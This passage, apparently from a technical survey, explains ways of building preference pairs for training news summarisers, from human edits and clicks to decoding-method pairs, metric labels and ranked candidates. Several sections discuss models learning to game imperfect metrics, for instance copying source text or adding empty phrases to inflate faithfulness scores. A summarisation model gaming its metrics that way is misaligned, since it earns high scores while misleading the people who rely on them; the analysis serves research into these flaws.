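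The interface also doesn't link claims to a source text, which annotators need to judge faithfulness. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that does. A language model first lists the facts in a witness's testimony, with page and line numbers. The prototype then colours the facts found in both summaries and those found in only one, and lists those that both leave out. Clicking a fact opens the passage it came from. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, and the prototype flags the claim because the testimony gives the amount but never mentions life insurance. An annotator could easily miss this error in a transcript of thousands of lines. Farzi and colleagues did not measure whether the prototype makes people more accurate.

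Annotators who get help from AI may simply accept the model's answer. The annotators for *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) got help with finding evidence but normally no suggested labels. For each statement they checked in a summary, they saw highlights on the quarter of the source sentences most similar to it. In difficult cases they could ask language models for a judgement, but they had to consult at least three and then decide for themselves.

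This seems a sensible model for news. Highlighting would let an annotator go straight from "three months" to the sentence with "eight months". It would help less with an invented cost of £4 million, because the annotator has to check that no sentence in the article supports the figure.

### Edits as preference pairs

A person can also correct a summary instead of choosing between two. The original becomes the rejected summary, and the corrected version becomes the chosen one. In translation, publishers pay people to correct machine output and then discard the raw version. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) argues that discarding it wastes information, since every correction is a judgement about what was wrong with the original. A newsroom that corrects AI summaries before publication could collect pairs by keeping both versions.

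Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, did this with medical notes. Doctors and scribes corrected AI summaries of consultations as part of their normal work, for example by changing "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain". They changed only 6% of the tokens on average. The figure was 46% when independently written reference summaries were used instead of the corrections. Edited pairs are therefore worded very similarly, like the eight-month and three-month summaries, and the difference shows what the editor objected to.

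Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the edited pairs with DPO and with their own method, then checked on new pairs how often training had favoured the edited version over the original. With DPO, it did so for 48% or 53% of the pairs, depending on β, which is about chance. Their own method reached 59%. It aligns the two versions word by word, lowers the probability of words that the editor removed, and raises the probability of words that the editor added or kept. They suspect that DPO struggles because it penalises the whole rejected summary, most of which the editor had left unchanged. GPT-2 is very small, so the result may not hold for current models.

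A larger experiment also found problems with DPO alone. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 20,000 summaries and another edit them to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A thorough editor applied all the preferences, while a partial editor applied only some each time. After training, the researchers measured how much the thorough editor still had to change as a share of the summary's length, so a lower score is better.

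| Training | Edits from the thorough editor | Edits from the partial editor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SFT on the edited summaries | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO on the pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

With the thorough editor's pairs, DPO alone made the model worse than it was without training, while adding the SFT loss gave by far the best result. One likely reason is that the SFT loss directly raises the probability of the edited summary, which can fall under DPO alone. In an email-writing task, however, DPO alone did slightly better than the combination. The simulated editors' preferences were about style, so the experiment doesn't measure how well either method teaches a model to avoid factual errors.

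Edited pairs also differ from ordinary ones because the chosen summary depends on the rejected one. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model still applies under one condition:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that an editor turns summary y of article x into y′, and π* is the ideal model. If the ideal model would write "eight months" 20 times as often as "three months", editors must be 20 times as likely to change "three" to "eight" as to change "eight" to "three". This is at least roughly plausible for factual corrections, but it is doubtful for matters of taste, where two editors may keep undoing each other's changes. Yao and colleagues point out that an edit alone doesn't show whether the editor was correcting an error or following a personal preference.

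Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, and other people then preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. If a single judge is right only about 83% of the time, we would expect a figure like this even if every edit were an improvement. The figure fell to 76.4% when the edit made the summary shorter. Either cutting text is harder to get right, or people undervalue good cuts because they like longer summaries.

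A summary that the editor leaves unchanged produces no pair, because the chosen and rejected versions would be identical. Pairs made from edits therefore include only the faults that editors notice.

### Clicks as preference pairs

Readers can also provide preferences without knowing it. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization...*, used clicks in Baidu's search engine. They sampled popular queries and generated alternative summaries with different decoding methods. For a given query and web page, the system showed two alternatives at the same position in the results, since people click more on results near the top. The researchers kept only the pairs in which clicks clearly and consistently favoured one summary, and used them for DPO.

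Adding the DPO stage raised ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in two-word sequences with summaries by professional annotators, from 45.87 to 51.33. This suggests that clicks carry some information about quality, though part of the gain may have come from the further rounds of SFT that the researchers alternated with DPO. In live use, the complete system raised the click-through rate by 0.81% over Baidu's previous system, but that comparison also includes every other change to the system.

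For news, clicks are a much riskier signal. People decide whether to click before they have read the article, so they can't tell whether the summary is faithful to it. Baidu's summaries consist of sentences taken from the page, which limits how wrong they can be. A model that writes its own sentences can invent facts, and a summary with an invented £4 million repair bill might well attract more clicks than an accurate one. A complete summary may also lose clicks, because someone who has learned that the bridge will close for eight months from March has less need to open the article. Clicks could still help to choose between two summaries that an annotator has checked against the article.

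## Pairing a model's outputs under different decoding methods

A model can also generate its own pairs, without annotators or readers. In the version that takes the least work, the model summarises each article twice, once with a decoding method that is usually faithful and once with one that usually isn't, and each summary is labelled according to the method that produced it. Choi and colleagues call this model-based preference optimisation. They always use the beam-search summary as the chosen one and a randomly sampled summary as the rejected one. They deliberately avoided automatic metrics, because a model trained towards an imperfect metric can learn to score well on it without getting better at the task.

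### Beam search over random sampling

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, Mistral 7B and LLaMA2 7B, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT. For the XSum pairs, each model summarised about 11,300 articles from the validation set, giving one pair per article. Beam search kept track of six unfinished summaries at a time. The sampling temperature was 5 for GPT-J and 1 for the other two models. One pass of DPO with a β of 0.5 took about an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

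For the bridge story, beam search would probably return the sentence with "eight months". A sample at temperature 1 might read, "Shop owners fear for trade after the council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for three months." The sample is fluent and mostly true, but it gets the length of the closure wrong, a mistake the model could easily make again.

A sample at temperature 5 is much worse, because this setting raises each probability to the power of one fifth before rescaling. "Eight", at 70%, gets a weight of 0.93, while a word with a probability of one in a million gets 0.06. If 10,000 unrelated words each have that probability, together they make up 1% of the draws at temperature 1 but more than 99% at temperature 5. GPT-J's rejected summaries must therefore have been close to strings of random words.

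The AlignScores are consistent with this. AlignScore splits the article and the summary into chunks, and a trained model rates how well each article chunk supports each summary chunk. The score is the average of each summary chunk's highest rating. On XSum, GPT-J's chosen summaries averaged 64.6 and its rejected ones 14.3. The gap was narrower for Mistral (66.8 against 43.5) and LLaMA2 (66.6 against 47.7).

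The next table shows the models' XSum AlignScores after training, with beam search scores first and greedy decoding scores in brackets. The middle column is for models that had more SFT on only the chosen summaries.

| Model | Before | SFT on chosen summaries only | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 64.0 (52.7) | 66.4 (40.7) | 65.3 (54.4) |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 (60.0) | 63.7 (61.1) | 68.6 (64.6) |
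| LLaMA2 7B | 65.8 (57.6) | 47.0 (39.9) | 67.3 (60.5) |

DPO gave small but consistent gains, while SFT on the chosen summaries alone gave erratic results. The rejected summaries therefore seem to contribute something, even when they are poor. For all three models, greedy decoding improved more than beam search. Apparently the models partly learned to produce summaries with greedy decoding that were more like the ones they already produced with beam search. This has some practical value, because beam search took Choi and colleagues three to four times as long. But a developer who already uses beam search gains only one or two points.

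On TL;DR, GPT-J reached an AlignScore of 91.6 with these pairs, against 88.1 after DPO on OpenAI's human comparisons. To check AlignScore, Choi and colleagues had ten students compare the two models' summaries of 100 posts on which one model scored above 50 and the other did not. The students preferred the higher-scoring summary for 69 posts. AlignScore is therefore informative, but it is a poor substitute for a human reader, even on posts picked for a clear difference in score.

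### More copying with each round

Choi and colleagues also repeated the procedure on TL;DR for three rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new chosen summaries by beam search, and the original SFT model wrote the rejected ones at temperatures of 5, then 3, then 1. The summaries became more faithful, but they also copied more from the posts. In one example, a post asks what training to become an anesthesiologist is like. The SFT model's summary begins, "I want to become an anesthesiologist." After the third round, the summary begins with the post's title, word for word: "Any doctors or med students lurking?"

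According to the researchers, the SFT model's beam-search summaries already tend slightly towards copying. Since those summaries are always the chosen ones, each round strengthens that tendency. Copying is an easy way to be faithful, and the rule does not penalize it.

### Why the rule mislabels some pairs

The rule relies on a difference between averages. Choi and colleagues cite Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), who compared decoding methods in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* using BART, a summariser with 406 million parameters. They used automatic metrics and had crowdworkers rate 200 summaries per method and dataset for factual errors. The sampling method was nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most probable ones.

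| Decoding method | CNN/DailyMail summaries without factual errors | XSum summaries without factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Greedy | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 81.5% | 32.0% |

On XSum, more than half of the beam-search summaries contained an error. Greedy decoding did better by only 1.5 points, or three summaries out of 200, but these ratings still give no reason to prefer beam search on XSum.

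From these percentages we can estimate how often the rule would pick the wrong summary when exactly one of the two is free of errors. If errors in the two summaries are independent, then on XSum only the beam search summary is error-free in 0.435 × 0.68 = 29.6% of pairs, and only the nucleus sampling summary is error-free in 0.565 × 0.32 = 18.1%. The rule would mislabel the second group, which makes up 18.1 / (29.6 + 18.1) = 38% of the pairs with exactly one error-free summary.

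| Rejected summary written by | Wrong labels, CNN/DailyMail | Wrong labels, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 8% | 38% |
| Greedy decoding | 20% | 52% |

These figures are rough. Two summaries of a difficult article are likely to go wrong together, which would lower most of the figures, and temperature 5 produces much worse text than nucleus sampling. But the table does show why the rule is less reliable for close pairs. The smaller the average difference between two decoding methods, the less the choice of method predicts which summary in a pair is better.

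In the bridge story, beam search can produce the wrong summary when greedy decoding produces the right one. Suppose again that the model gives "eight" a probability of 70% and "three" 20%. After "eight", the probability is spread over several ways to finish the sentence, and the most likely has 20%. After "three", one ending has 80%. The eight-month summary therefore has a total probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, and the three-month summary has 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so beam search returns "three months". Greedy decoding takes the most probable word first and correctly returns "eight months". A rule that always labels the beam search summary as chosen would train the model to prefer the wrong number here.

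Choi and colleagues tried pairing beam search with greedy decoding, on TL;DR with GPT-J. AlignScore fell from 89.2 to 52.0. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference summary, fell from 26.7 to 0.9, so the model had practically stopped writing summaries. They suspected that the two summaries in each pair were too similar to give the model a clear training signal.

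They also reversed the usual labels, so that the temperature-5 text was always chosen and the beam-search summary always rejected. AlignScore fell only to 87.6. Strings of random words apparently have little influence on what the model normally writes, whether they are chosen or rejected.

The same weakness also occurs in question answering. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025), a model writes the rejected answers without seeing the source passage. These answers can still be right, because the model may know the fact from its earlier training. The method therefore also checks that the chosen answer has the higher faithfulness score.

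### Labelling each pair with two metrics

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, apply that idea to summaries. They score both summaries in every pair, so the beam-search summary can be either the chosen or the rejected one. This lets them use pairs whose summaries differ very little. One kind of pair contains the best and second-best candidates from the same beam search, and the other contains the best beam-search candidate and the greedy summary.

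Two inexpensive metrics do the scoring. SBERTScore turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares directions:

$$\text{SBERTScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\cos(s_i, d_j)$$

Here s_1 to s_n are the sentence vectors of the summary, and the d_j are those of the article. Each summary sentence gets the similarity of its closest match in the article, and the score is the average of these similarities.

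The second metric, SummaC, uses an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to use such models on summaries failed, and according to *SUMMAC*, ranking summaries with one could even increase the number of errors. SummaC scores every summary sentence against every article sentence and counts how many scores fall into each range. A small trained layer then turns the counts into a single score.

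Two metrics are useful because they catch different errors. In *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024) found that SBERTScore was especially good at recognising correct summaries and that a combination of methods detected more types of error. But the scores are on different scales, so adding them would require weights. The 2026 method avoids this by recording only which of the two summaries each metric rates as better. It drops the pair if the metrics disagree.

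In the bridge example, beam search produced the three-month summary and greedy decoding produced the eight-month one. SummaC should score the eight-month summary higher, because a sentence in the article contradicts "three". SBERTScore might score either one higher, since two sentences that differ in one number have almost the same vector. If both metrics score the eight-month summary higher, the pair goes into training with the right label. If they disagree, the pair is left out. The pair goes into training with the wrong label only if both metrics score the three-month summary higher.

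Pairs with no factual difference are harder to handle. Suppose the two best beam-search candidates are identical except that one has "while engineers replace corroded supports" and the other has "as engineers replace corroded supports". Both are faithful, but their scores will still differ slightly. If both metrics happen to score the same candidate higher, this pair also goes into training and teaches the model to prefer "while" or "as".

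In a test on 1,000 pairs per model, the two metrics disagreed on 29% to 37% of the XSum pairs and 27% to 31% of the TL;DR pairs. They disagreed on 28.6% of BART's XSum pairs, almost exactly the rate at which two of OpenAI's labellers disagreed. If the metrics are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, either one alone would mislabel about 173 of those 1,000 pairs. Removing the pairs on which they disagree would leave 714, about 30 of them mislabelled. For LLaMA, where the metrics disagreed on 37.3% of pairs, about 90% of the remaining labels would be right under the same assumptions.

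The independence assumption is optimistic. Both metrics match summary sentences to single article sentences, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. In the bridge example, the chosen summary takes the vote from the article's first sentence, the duration from the second and the repairs from the third. No single article sentence supports all of it, so even a perfect entailment model would find no complete match, though it would find one for a sentence copied from the article.

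### Results on four models

Ye and colleagues trained BART, GPT-J, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. BART and GPT-J had already gone through SFT on summaries, while the other two were used as released. For comparison, they also trained each model on its own close pairs with the beam-search rule, always choosing the best candidate. The table shows AlignScores on XSum for whichever kind of close pair worked better with each method.

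| Model | Before | Beam-search rule | Two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

BART, by far the smallest of the four models, ended up level with LLaMA as released. LLaMA and DeepSeek had less room to improve. Ye and colleagues offer another possible reason for DeepSeek's small gain. The model reasons in writing before it summarises, but the metrics score only the final summary, so the preference label doesn't reflect errors in the reasoning.

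The comparison puts the beam-search rule at a disadvantage, because Choi and colleagues designed it for pairs that are far apart and had already found that it fails on close ones. The harm also depends on the metric. Under the rule, FactCC, another entailment-based measure, rose for all four models, including GPT-J, where it went from 62.4 to 73.8 even though AlignScore fell. But FactCC rose further with the two-metric labels for every model, so those labels score better than the rule on both AlignScore and FactCC.

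The gains on TL;DR were smaller. BART's score rose from 84.9 to 94.2, and the other models gained between 1.8 and 4.2 points. Although training made the summaries more faithful, an AI judge of overall quality usually preferred the ones from before training.

Ye and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to measure how much each contributes. With BART on XSum and pairs from the same beam search, labels from SBERTScore alone gave an AlignScore of 71.4, and labels from SummaC alone gave 79.7. Using both metrics without filtering the pairs gave 78.5, slightly worse than SummaC alone, which they think is because contradictory labels ended up in training. Dropping the pairs on which the two metrics disagreed raised the score to 86.6.

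The filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons across four models, two datasets and two kinds of pair. The other five included all four comparisons for BART and GPT-J on TL;DR, where scores fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points. These models already scored about 94 to 96 without the filter, so perhaps there were few wrong labels to remove and the filter mostly reduced the amount of data.

### The same pairs with different labels

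The most informative experiment kept the model (BART) and dataset (XSum) fixed and varied the labels and the similarity of the paired summaries. One summary in each pair was always the best beam-search candidate. BART scored 61.9 before training.

| Other summary in the pair | Similarity (0 to 100) | Beam-search rule | Two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam candidate | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
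| Greedy | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

Training on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries made the model collapse when the labels came from the rule, but worked very well when they came from the metrics. Similarity between the paired summaries therefore can't by itself explain the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw on TL;DR. Pairs from a single beam search also count against that explanation, because they were even more alike and training on them with the rule's labels left the score almost unchanged.

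Wrong labels are the obvious alternative explanation, and Ye and colleagues favour it. They probably don't fully explain the collapse, because purely random labels should leave the model roughly unchanged. The direction of the errors may also matter. If the greedy summary is always rejected, every pair pushes the model away from its own most probable words, whether or not they are correct. With labels from the metrics, the greedy summary is sometimes the chosen one, so these pushes partly cancel out. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could assign the labels at random and check whether the model still collapses.

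The choice of labels matters much less with random samples. Most of them are worse than the beam-search summary, so the rule is usually right and there are fewer mistakes for the metrics to correct. The 66.4 also comes from Choi and colleagues' own experiments, so some of the difference from 72.0 may be due to the training set-up. Even with more accurate labels, the results for random samples didn't come close to those for the other pairs. Ye and colleagues think the random samples were too easy for BART to learn much from. In the bridge example, a model that rarely writes nonsense about the bridge gains little from learning to avoid it, but it might actually make the "three months" error.

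### What the metrics may be rewarding

All of these gains are measured with AlignScore, and the labels come from SummaC and SBERTScore. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested AlignScore and SummaC on summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. SummaC's scores didn't rise after the corrections. This is worrying for pairs like the eight-month and three-month summaries, which also differ by only a small edit. Still, using SummaC labels alone raised BART's AlignScore by almost 18 points.

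Irrelevant additions also inflated both metrics' scores. When Ramprasad and Wallace appended random sentences from the source to an unfaithful summary, the scores rose disproportionately, even though the error was still there. Empty phrases also raised the scores. In one hand-picked example, adding a sentence that said the document supported the summary raised the AlignScore of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 33 to 76.

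A summariser trained on SummaC labels could therefore learn to copy, and the copying would improve its AlignScore. Choi and colleagues saw copying increase even though they didn't use a metric to label their pairs. Ye and colleagues found that their trained models left out details that might be wrong, which is a more legitimate way to become faithful, but they didn't report how much the models copied.

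For news, a developer can check for a copying bias before training by comparing what share of the two-word sequences in the chosen and rejected summaries also occur in the article. If the chosen summaries copy much more, the labels partly reflect a preference for copying. The developer can also read a few dozen of the preference pairs on which the metrics agree to see how many contain any factual difference.

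## Ranking several candidates with a metric, a reward model or an AI judge

A model can write ten or sixty summaries of an article as easily as the two from beam search and sampling. The common method is to sample several summaries, score each one, and use a high-scoring summary as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

The developer first decides which models write the candidates. The model in training is the obvious source, because its summaries contain its own errors. A mix of models gives a wider range of quality, but then the scores may mostly separate good models from bad ones. The developer then decides how many candidates to sample per article. A larger pool is more likely to contain both a very good and a very bad summary, but it takes more compute to generate and score.

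A metric, a reward model or an AI judge can then score the candidates. A metric takes little compute but usually covers only one quality, such as faithfulness. A reward model reflects human preferences, but someone has to collect those first. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that asks for a rating or a comparison. It needs no training, but it has its own biases.

After scoring the candidates, developers must choose which two summaries to keep and how far apart their scores must be. The best and worst are an obvious pair, although the worst may be so bad that a summariser learns little from it. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores removes the pairs most likely to have the wrong label.

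### An early version on news

In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked candidates with metrics and trained on the ranking without DPO. They used existing summarisers, BART for CNN/DailyMail and PEGASUS for XSum, and only 1,000 training articles from each dataset. They generated the candidates with diverse beam search, which keeps the summaries from being near-copies of each other.

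They tried two faithfulness metrics as scorers. BARTScore is the log-probability that a BART model assigns to the summary given the article. DAE scores how well the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary, then uses the lowest score. A single wrong word, such as "three" in "three months", can therefore give the whole summary a low score.

Training used every pair in the ranking instead of just two candidates per article. With S_1 as the best candidate, S_2 as the next and so on, the loss is

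$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\; f(S_j)-f(S_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

where f(S) is the log-probability of the summary under the model in training, adjusted for length, and λ is a margin. A pair stops adding to the loss once the better candidate is far enough ahead. Neighbours in the ranking need a lead of λ, while the first candidate needs a lead of 4λ over the fifth. The ranking thus supplies some of the information about distance that a single preference pair lacks. Chern and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on the reference summary.

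An expert annotator then checked 100 CNN/DailyMail and 200 XSum summaries from each model. For comparison, a third model was trained on candidates ranked by ROUGE.

| Scorer | Fully factual, CNN/DailyMail | Fully factual, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 38% |
| BARTScore | 99% | 51% |
| DAE | 99% | 50% |

These are large gains from 1,000 articles, although half of the XSum summaries still contained an error. The CNN/DailyMail result may partly reflect copying, since a sentence taken from the article would score well on both metrics. The annotator's average relevance rating on CNN/DailyMail also fell slightly, from 4.17 out of 5 with ROUGE to 3.96 with BARTScore and 4.04 with DAE.

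### FeedSum

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, applied the method on a much larger scale and compared several ways of scoring summaries. Their dataset, FeedSum, starts from 2,000 documents in each of seven domains: news from CNN/DailyMail, how-to guides, government reports, medical papers, everyday dialogues, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised the documents. Three were older, smaller summarisers (BART, PEGASUS and Flan-T5), seven were open language models, including Llama 3 70B, and three were commercial ones, including GPT-4 Turbo.

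This produced 182,000 summaries. Song and colleagues had a Llama 3 model score them in four different ways. After they excluded documents that were too long for the model and cases where its output was unusable, about 125,000 document-summary pairs remained.

| Set-up | Judge | Scores | Correlation with human scores | Share of rejected summaries from the three older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
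| Small judge, one score | Llama 3 8B | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.36 | 61% |
| Large judge, one score | Llama 3 70B | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Large judge, three scores | Llama 3 70B | Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, 1 to 5 each | 0.59 | 81% |
| Large judge, detailed check | Llama 3 70B | The same three qualities, as percentages | 0.65 | 31% |

In the detailed check, the judge looks for factual errors in every sentence of the summary. It also compares the summary with a list of key facts, which a language model extracts from the reference summary. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without errors. Completeness, which is close to what earlier sections call coverage, is the share of key facts that the summary contains. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact.

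All four set-ups used the same rule to make preference pairs. A summary could be chosen if it scored at least 4 out of 5 (or 80%). Another summary of the same document could be paired with it as the rejected one if it scored at least 1 point (or 20 percentage points) lower. When a summary had three scores, the rule used their average. Each set-up supplied 92,000 pairs, or more than six per document.

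Suppose the key facts of the bridge story are the 7-2 vote for closure, the start in March, the eight months and the new supports. The detailed check should then score the earlier versions roughly like this:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chosen summary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copied from the article | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
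| Padded | 100% | 100% | 67% | 89% |
| Dates missing | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| £4 million added | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| "Three months" | 0% | 75% | 100% | 58% |

Four of these summaries score at least 80%, and the rule allows seven pairs. In all seven, the rejected summary is one of the two with a factual error. The rule works well here because most of the summaries are a single sentence, so one error reduces faithfulness to zero. In a three-sentence summary that covers every key fact, one false sentence lowers faithfulness only to 67% and the average to 89%. That summary could be chosen despite the error, and its score is too close to that of a perfect summary for the rule to pair the two. For news, it would be safer to require every chosen summary to be fully faithful as well as have a high average.

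The scores also don't separate the copied version from the original. Because the key facts come from the reference summary, a point the reference leaves out doesn't count towards completeness.

### What the four set-ups taught the model

Song and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on each set of pairs. The first four columns of scores come from an automatic test that uses the same method as the detailed check. The last column is the average score that human raters gave for the same three qualities after reading 70 summaries from each model.

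| Training pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Small judge, one score | 83.6 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Large judge, one score | 87.8 | 59.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 82.0 |
| Large judge, three scores | 88.9 | 58.1 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 81.9 |
| Large judge, detailed check | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 87.9 |
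| None, but with Llama 3 70B | 93.1 | 59.6 | 48.7 | 67.1 | 80.1 |

The small judge's labels made the model less faithful, and the human raters found the same. Asking the large judge for three scores instead of one barely changed the average. The detailed check helped far more, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better than the untrained 70-billion-parameter one. The automatic test is biased towards this set-up because both use the same scoring method, but the human raters also ranked it first on all three qualities.

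The gain may come partly from a change in which models wrote the rejected summaries, as well as from more accurate scores. The three older summarisers wrote less than a quarter of the candidates, but in the other set-ups they supplied most of the rejected summaries. A model could learn from such pairs to avoid the style of BART and PEGASUS without learning much about its own mistakes. With the detailed check, 69% of the rejected summaries came from large language models. Since the scores and the mix of rejected summaries changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

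Song and colleagues also built pairs using one of the three detailed scores at a time. Pairs based on conciseness raised conciseness by 44 points but lowered completeness by 9. Pairs based on completeness raised it by 6 points and lowered faithfulness by 2. Pairs based on faithfulness raised it by 8 points with almost no loss in the other two scores, which is encouraging for news.

For comparison, they trained the same model with SFT on the highest-scoring summary of each document. The SFT model averaged 67.2 over the three qualities, compared with 73.5 for DPO. It also copied more, as the share of new words and phrases in its summaries fell from 70% to 59%, compared with 69% after DPO. SFT on the datasets' own reference summaries reduced faithfulness from 86.4 to 77.4, which is another reason not to treat references as chosen summaries by default.

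PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 61.9, which was worse than no training at all. Song and colleagues blame the reward model, which they trained from Llama 3 8B on the same pairs and which didn't reproduce the large judge's scores accurately enough. The result is therefore weak evidence about how PPO would do with a good reward model. They also tried KTO, which learns from summaries individually marked good or bad. Its average of 73.0 almost matched DPO's, but only because a gain in conciseness offset a drop in faithfulness to 80.9.

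Most of the benefit came from the first 13,000 pairs, which raised the average from 63.2 to 70.7. With 46,000 pairs the average was 73.0, so doubling the data again added only half a point.

### Keeping the better candidates

Two earlier studies began by sampling 64 summaries of each post from a single SFT model. Both used TL;DR and models that are now old, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute scores.

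*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) aims for pairs that resemble the output of the ideal model in the DPO derivation. Since nobody can sample from that model directly, the method samples summaries from the SFT model and discards them at a rate that depends on their reward.

Their scorer was T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAI's human comparisons. It predicted the human choice in 73% of held-out pairs. To turn comparisons into rewards, they compared every candidate with the same baseline summary. If the ranker gives a candidate a probability p of beating the baseline, the reward is log(p/(1 − p)). The method then accepts a candidate y with probability

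$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Suppose the best candidate has a 90% chance of beating the baseline. With β at 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues used, a candidate with an 80% chance gets through about 20% of the time, and one with a 50% chance only about 1% of the time. A β close to 0 would accept only the top scorer, which is risky if the ranker is wrong about it. A very large β would accept everything.

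The process stops when it has accepted eight summaries. Liu and colleagues grouped these into four pairs, and the ranker labelled the better summary in each. Even the rejected one is usually good for a summary from the SFT model.

They compared this with DPO on the original human comparisons and with DPO on eight unfiltered samples labelled by the same ranker. An AI judge compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries, and human raters picked the best of the three models' summaries for each post.

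| Training pairs | TL;DR wins over reference, AI judge | Picked as best, human raters | CNN/DailyMail wins over reference, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 67.7% | 21% | 37.4% |
| Unfiltered samples, labelled by the ranker | 69.0% | 10% | 38.6% |
| Accepted samples, labelled by the ranker | 71.9% | 48% | 39.7% |

The human raters clearly preferred the filtered version and liked the unfiltered version least, although the AI judge ranked the unfiltered version above training on human comparisons. New samples with machine labels are therefore not necessarily better than older pairs that people labelled.

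The news result tests transfer, because the summariser and the ranker had been trained only on Reddit. For the last two rows, Liu and colleagues generated new pairs from CNN/DailyMail articles. The gain was small, and the summaries still lost to the highlights most of the time. The advantage on TL;DR nearly disappeared when they trained an 11-billion-parameter summariser instead of the original 770-million-parameter one. The AI judge's win rates were then 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0%.

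### Best against worst

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used candidate summaries to train a reward model instead of a summariser. They first trained a preference model on half of OpenAI's comparisons. For each post in the other half, this model picked the best and the worst of 64 new summaries through a knockout tournament, in which winners then play winners and losers play losers. This takes 94 comparisons, while comparing every candidate with every other would take 2,016.

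The final reward model was trained on an equal mix of human comparisons and these new pairs. The table shows how often it matched held-out human choices, and how often a separate preference model rated the summary it scored highest out of 64 above a single random one.

| Training data | Agreement with human choices | Wins for its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
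| With pairs of two random summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on pairs of random summaries did slight harm, which Pace and colleagues attribute to wrong labels. The first preference model was right on 72.5% of human comparisons. If true quality and the model's errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the model would label two random summaries correctly 72.5% of the time, the best against a random one about 88% of the time, and the best against the worst over 99% of the time.

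Label noise can't be the whole explanation, because best-against-random pairs gave the lowest agreement with human choices even though, by this estimate, they have far fewer wrong labels than random pairs. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a search through 64 candidates tends to find ones that the scorer misjudges. A scorer that overrates confident inventions could rank the £4 million summary first. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of such a problem with up to 64 candidates, but they measured overall preference, not faithfulness.

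Dropping the pairs with the least confident labels improved the reward model further. Stiennon and colleagues found the opposite with human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that dropping human comparisons leaves too little data, while a model can always generate more pairs. A person's judgment on a close pair may also be more informative than a model's guess.

### AI judges as labellers

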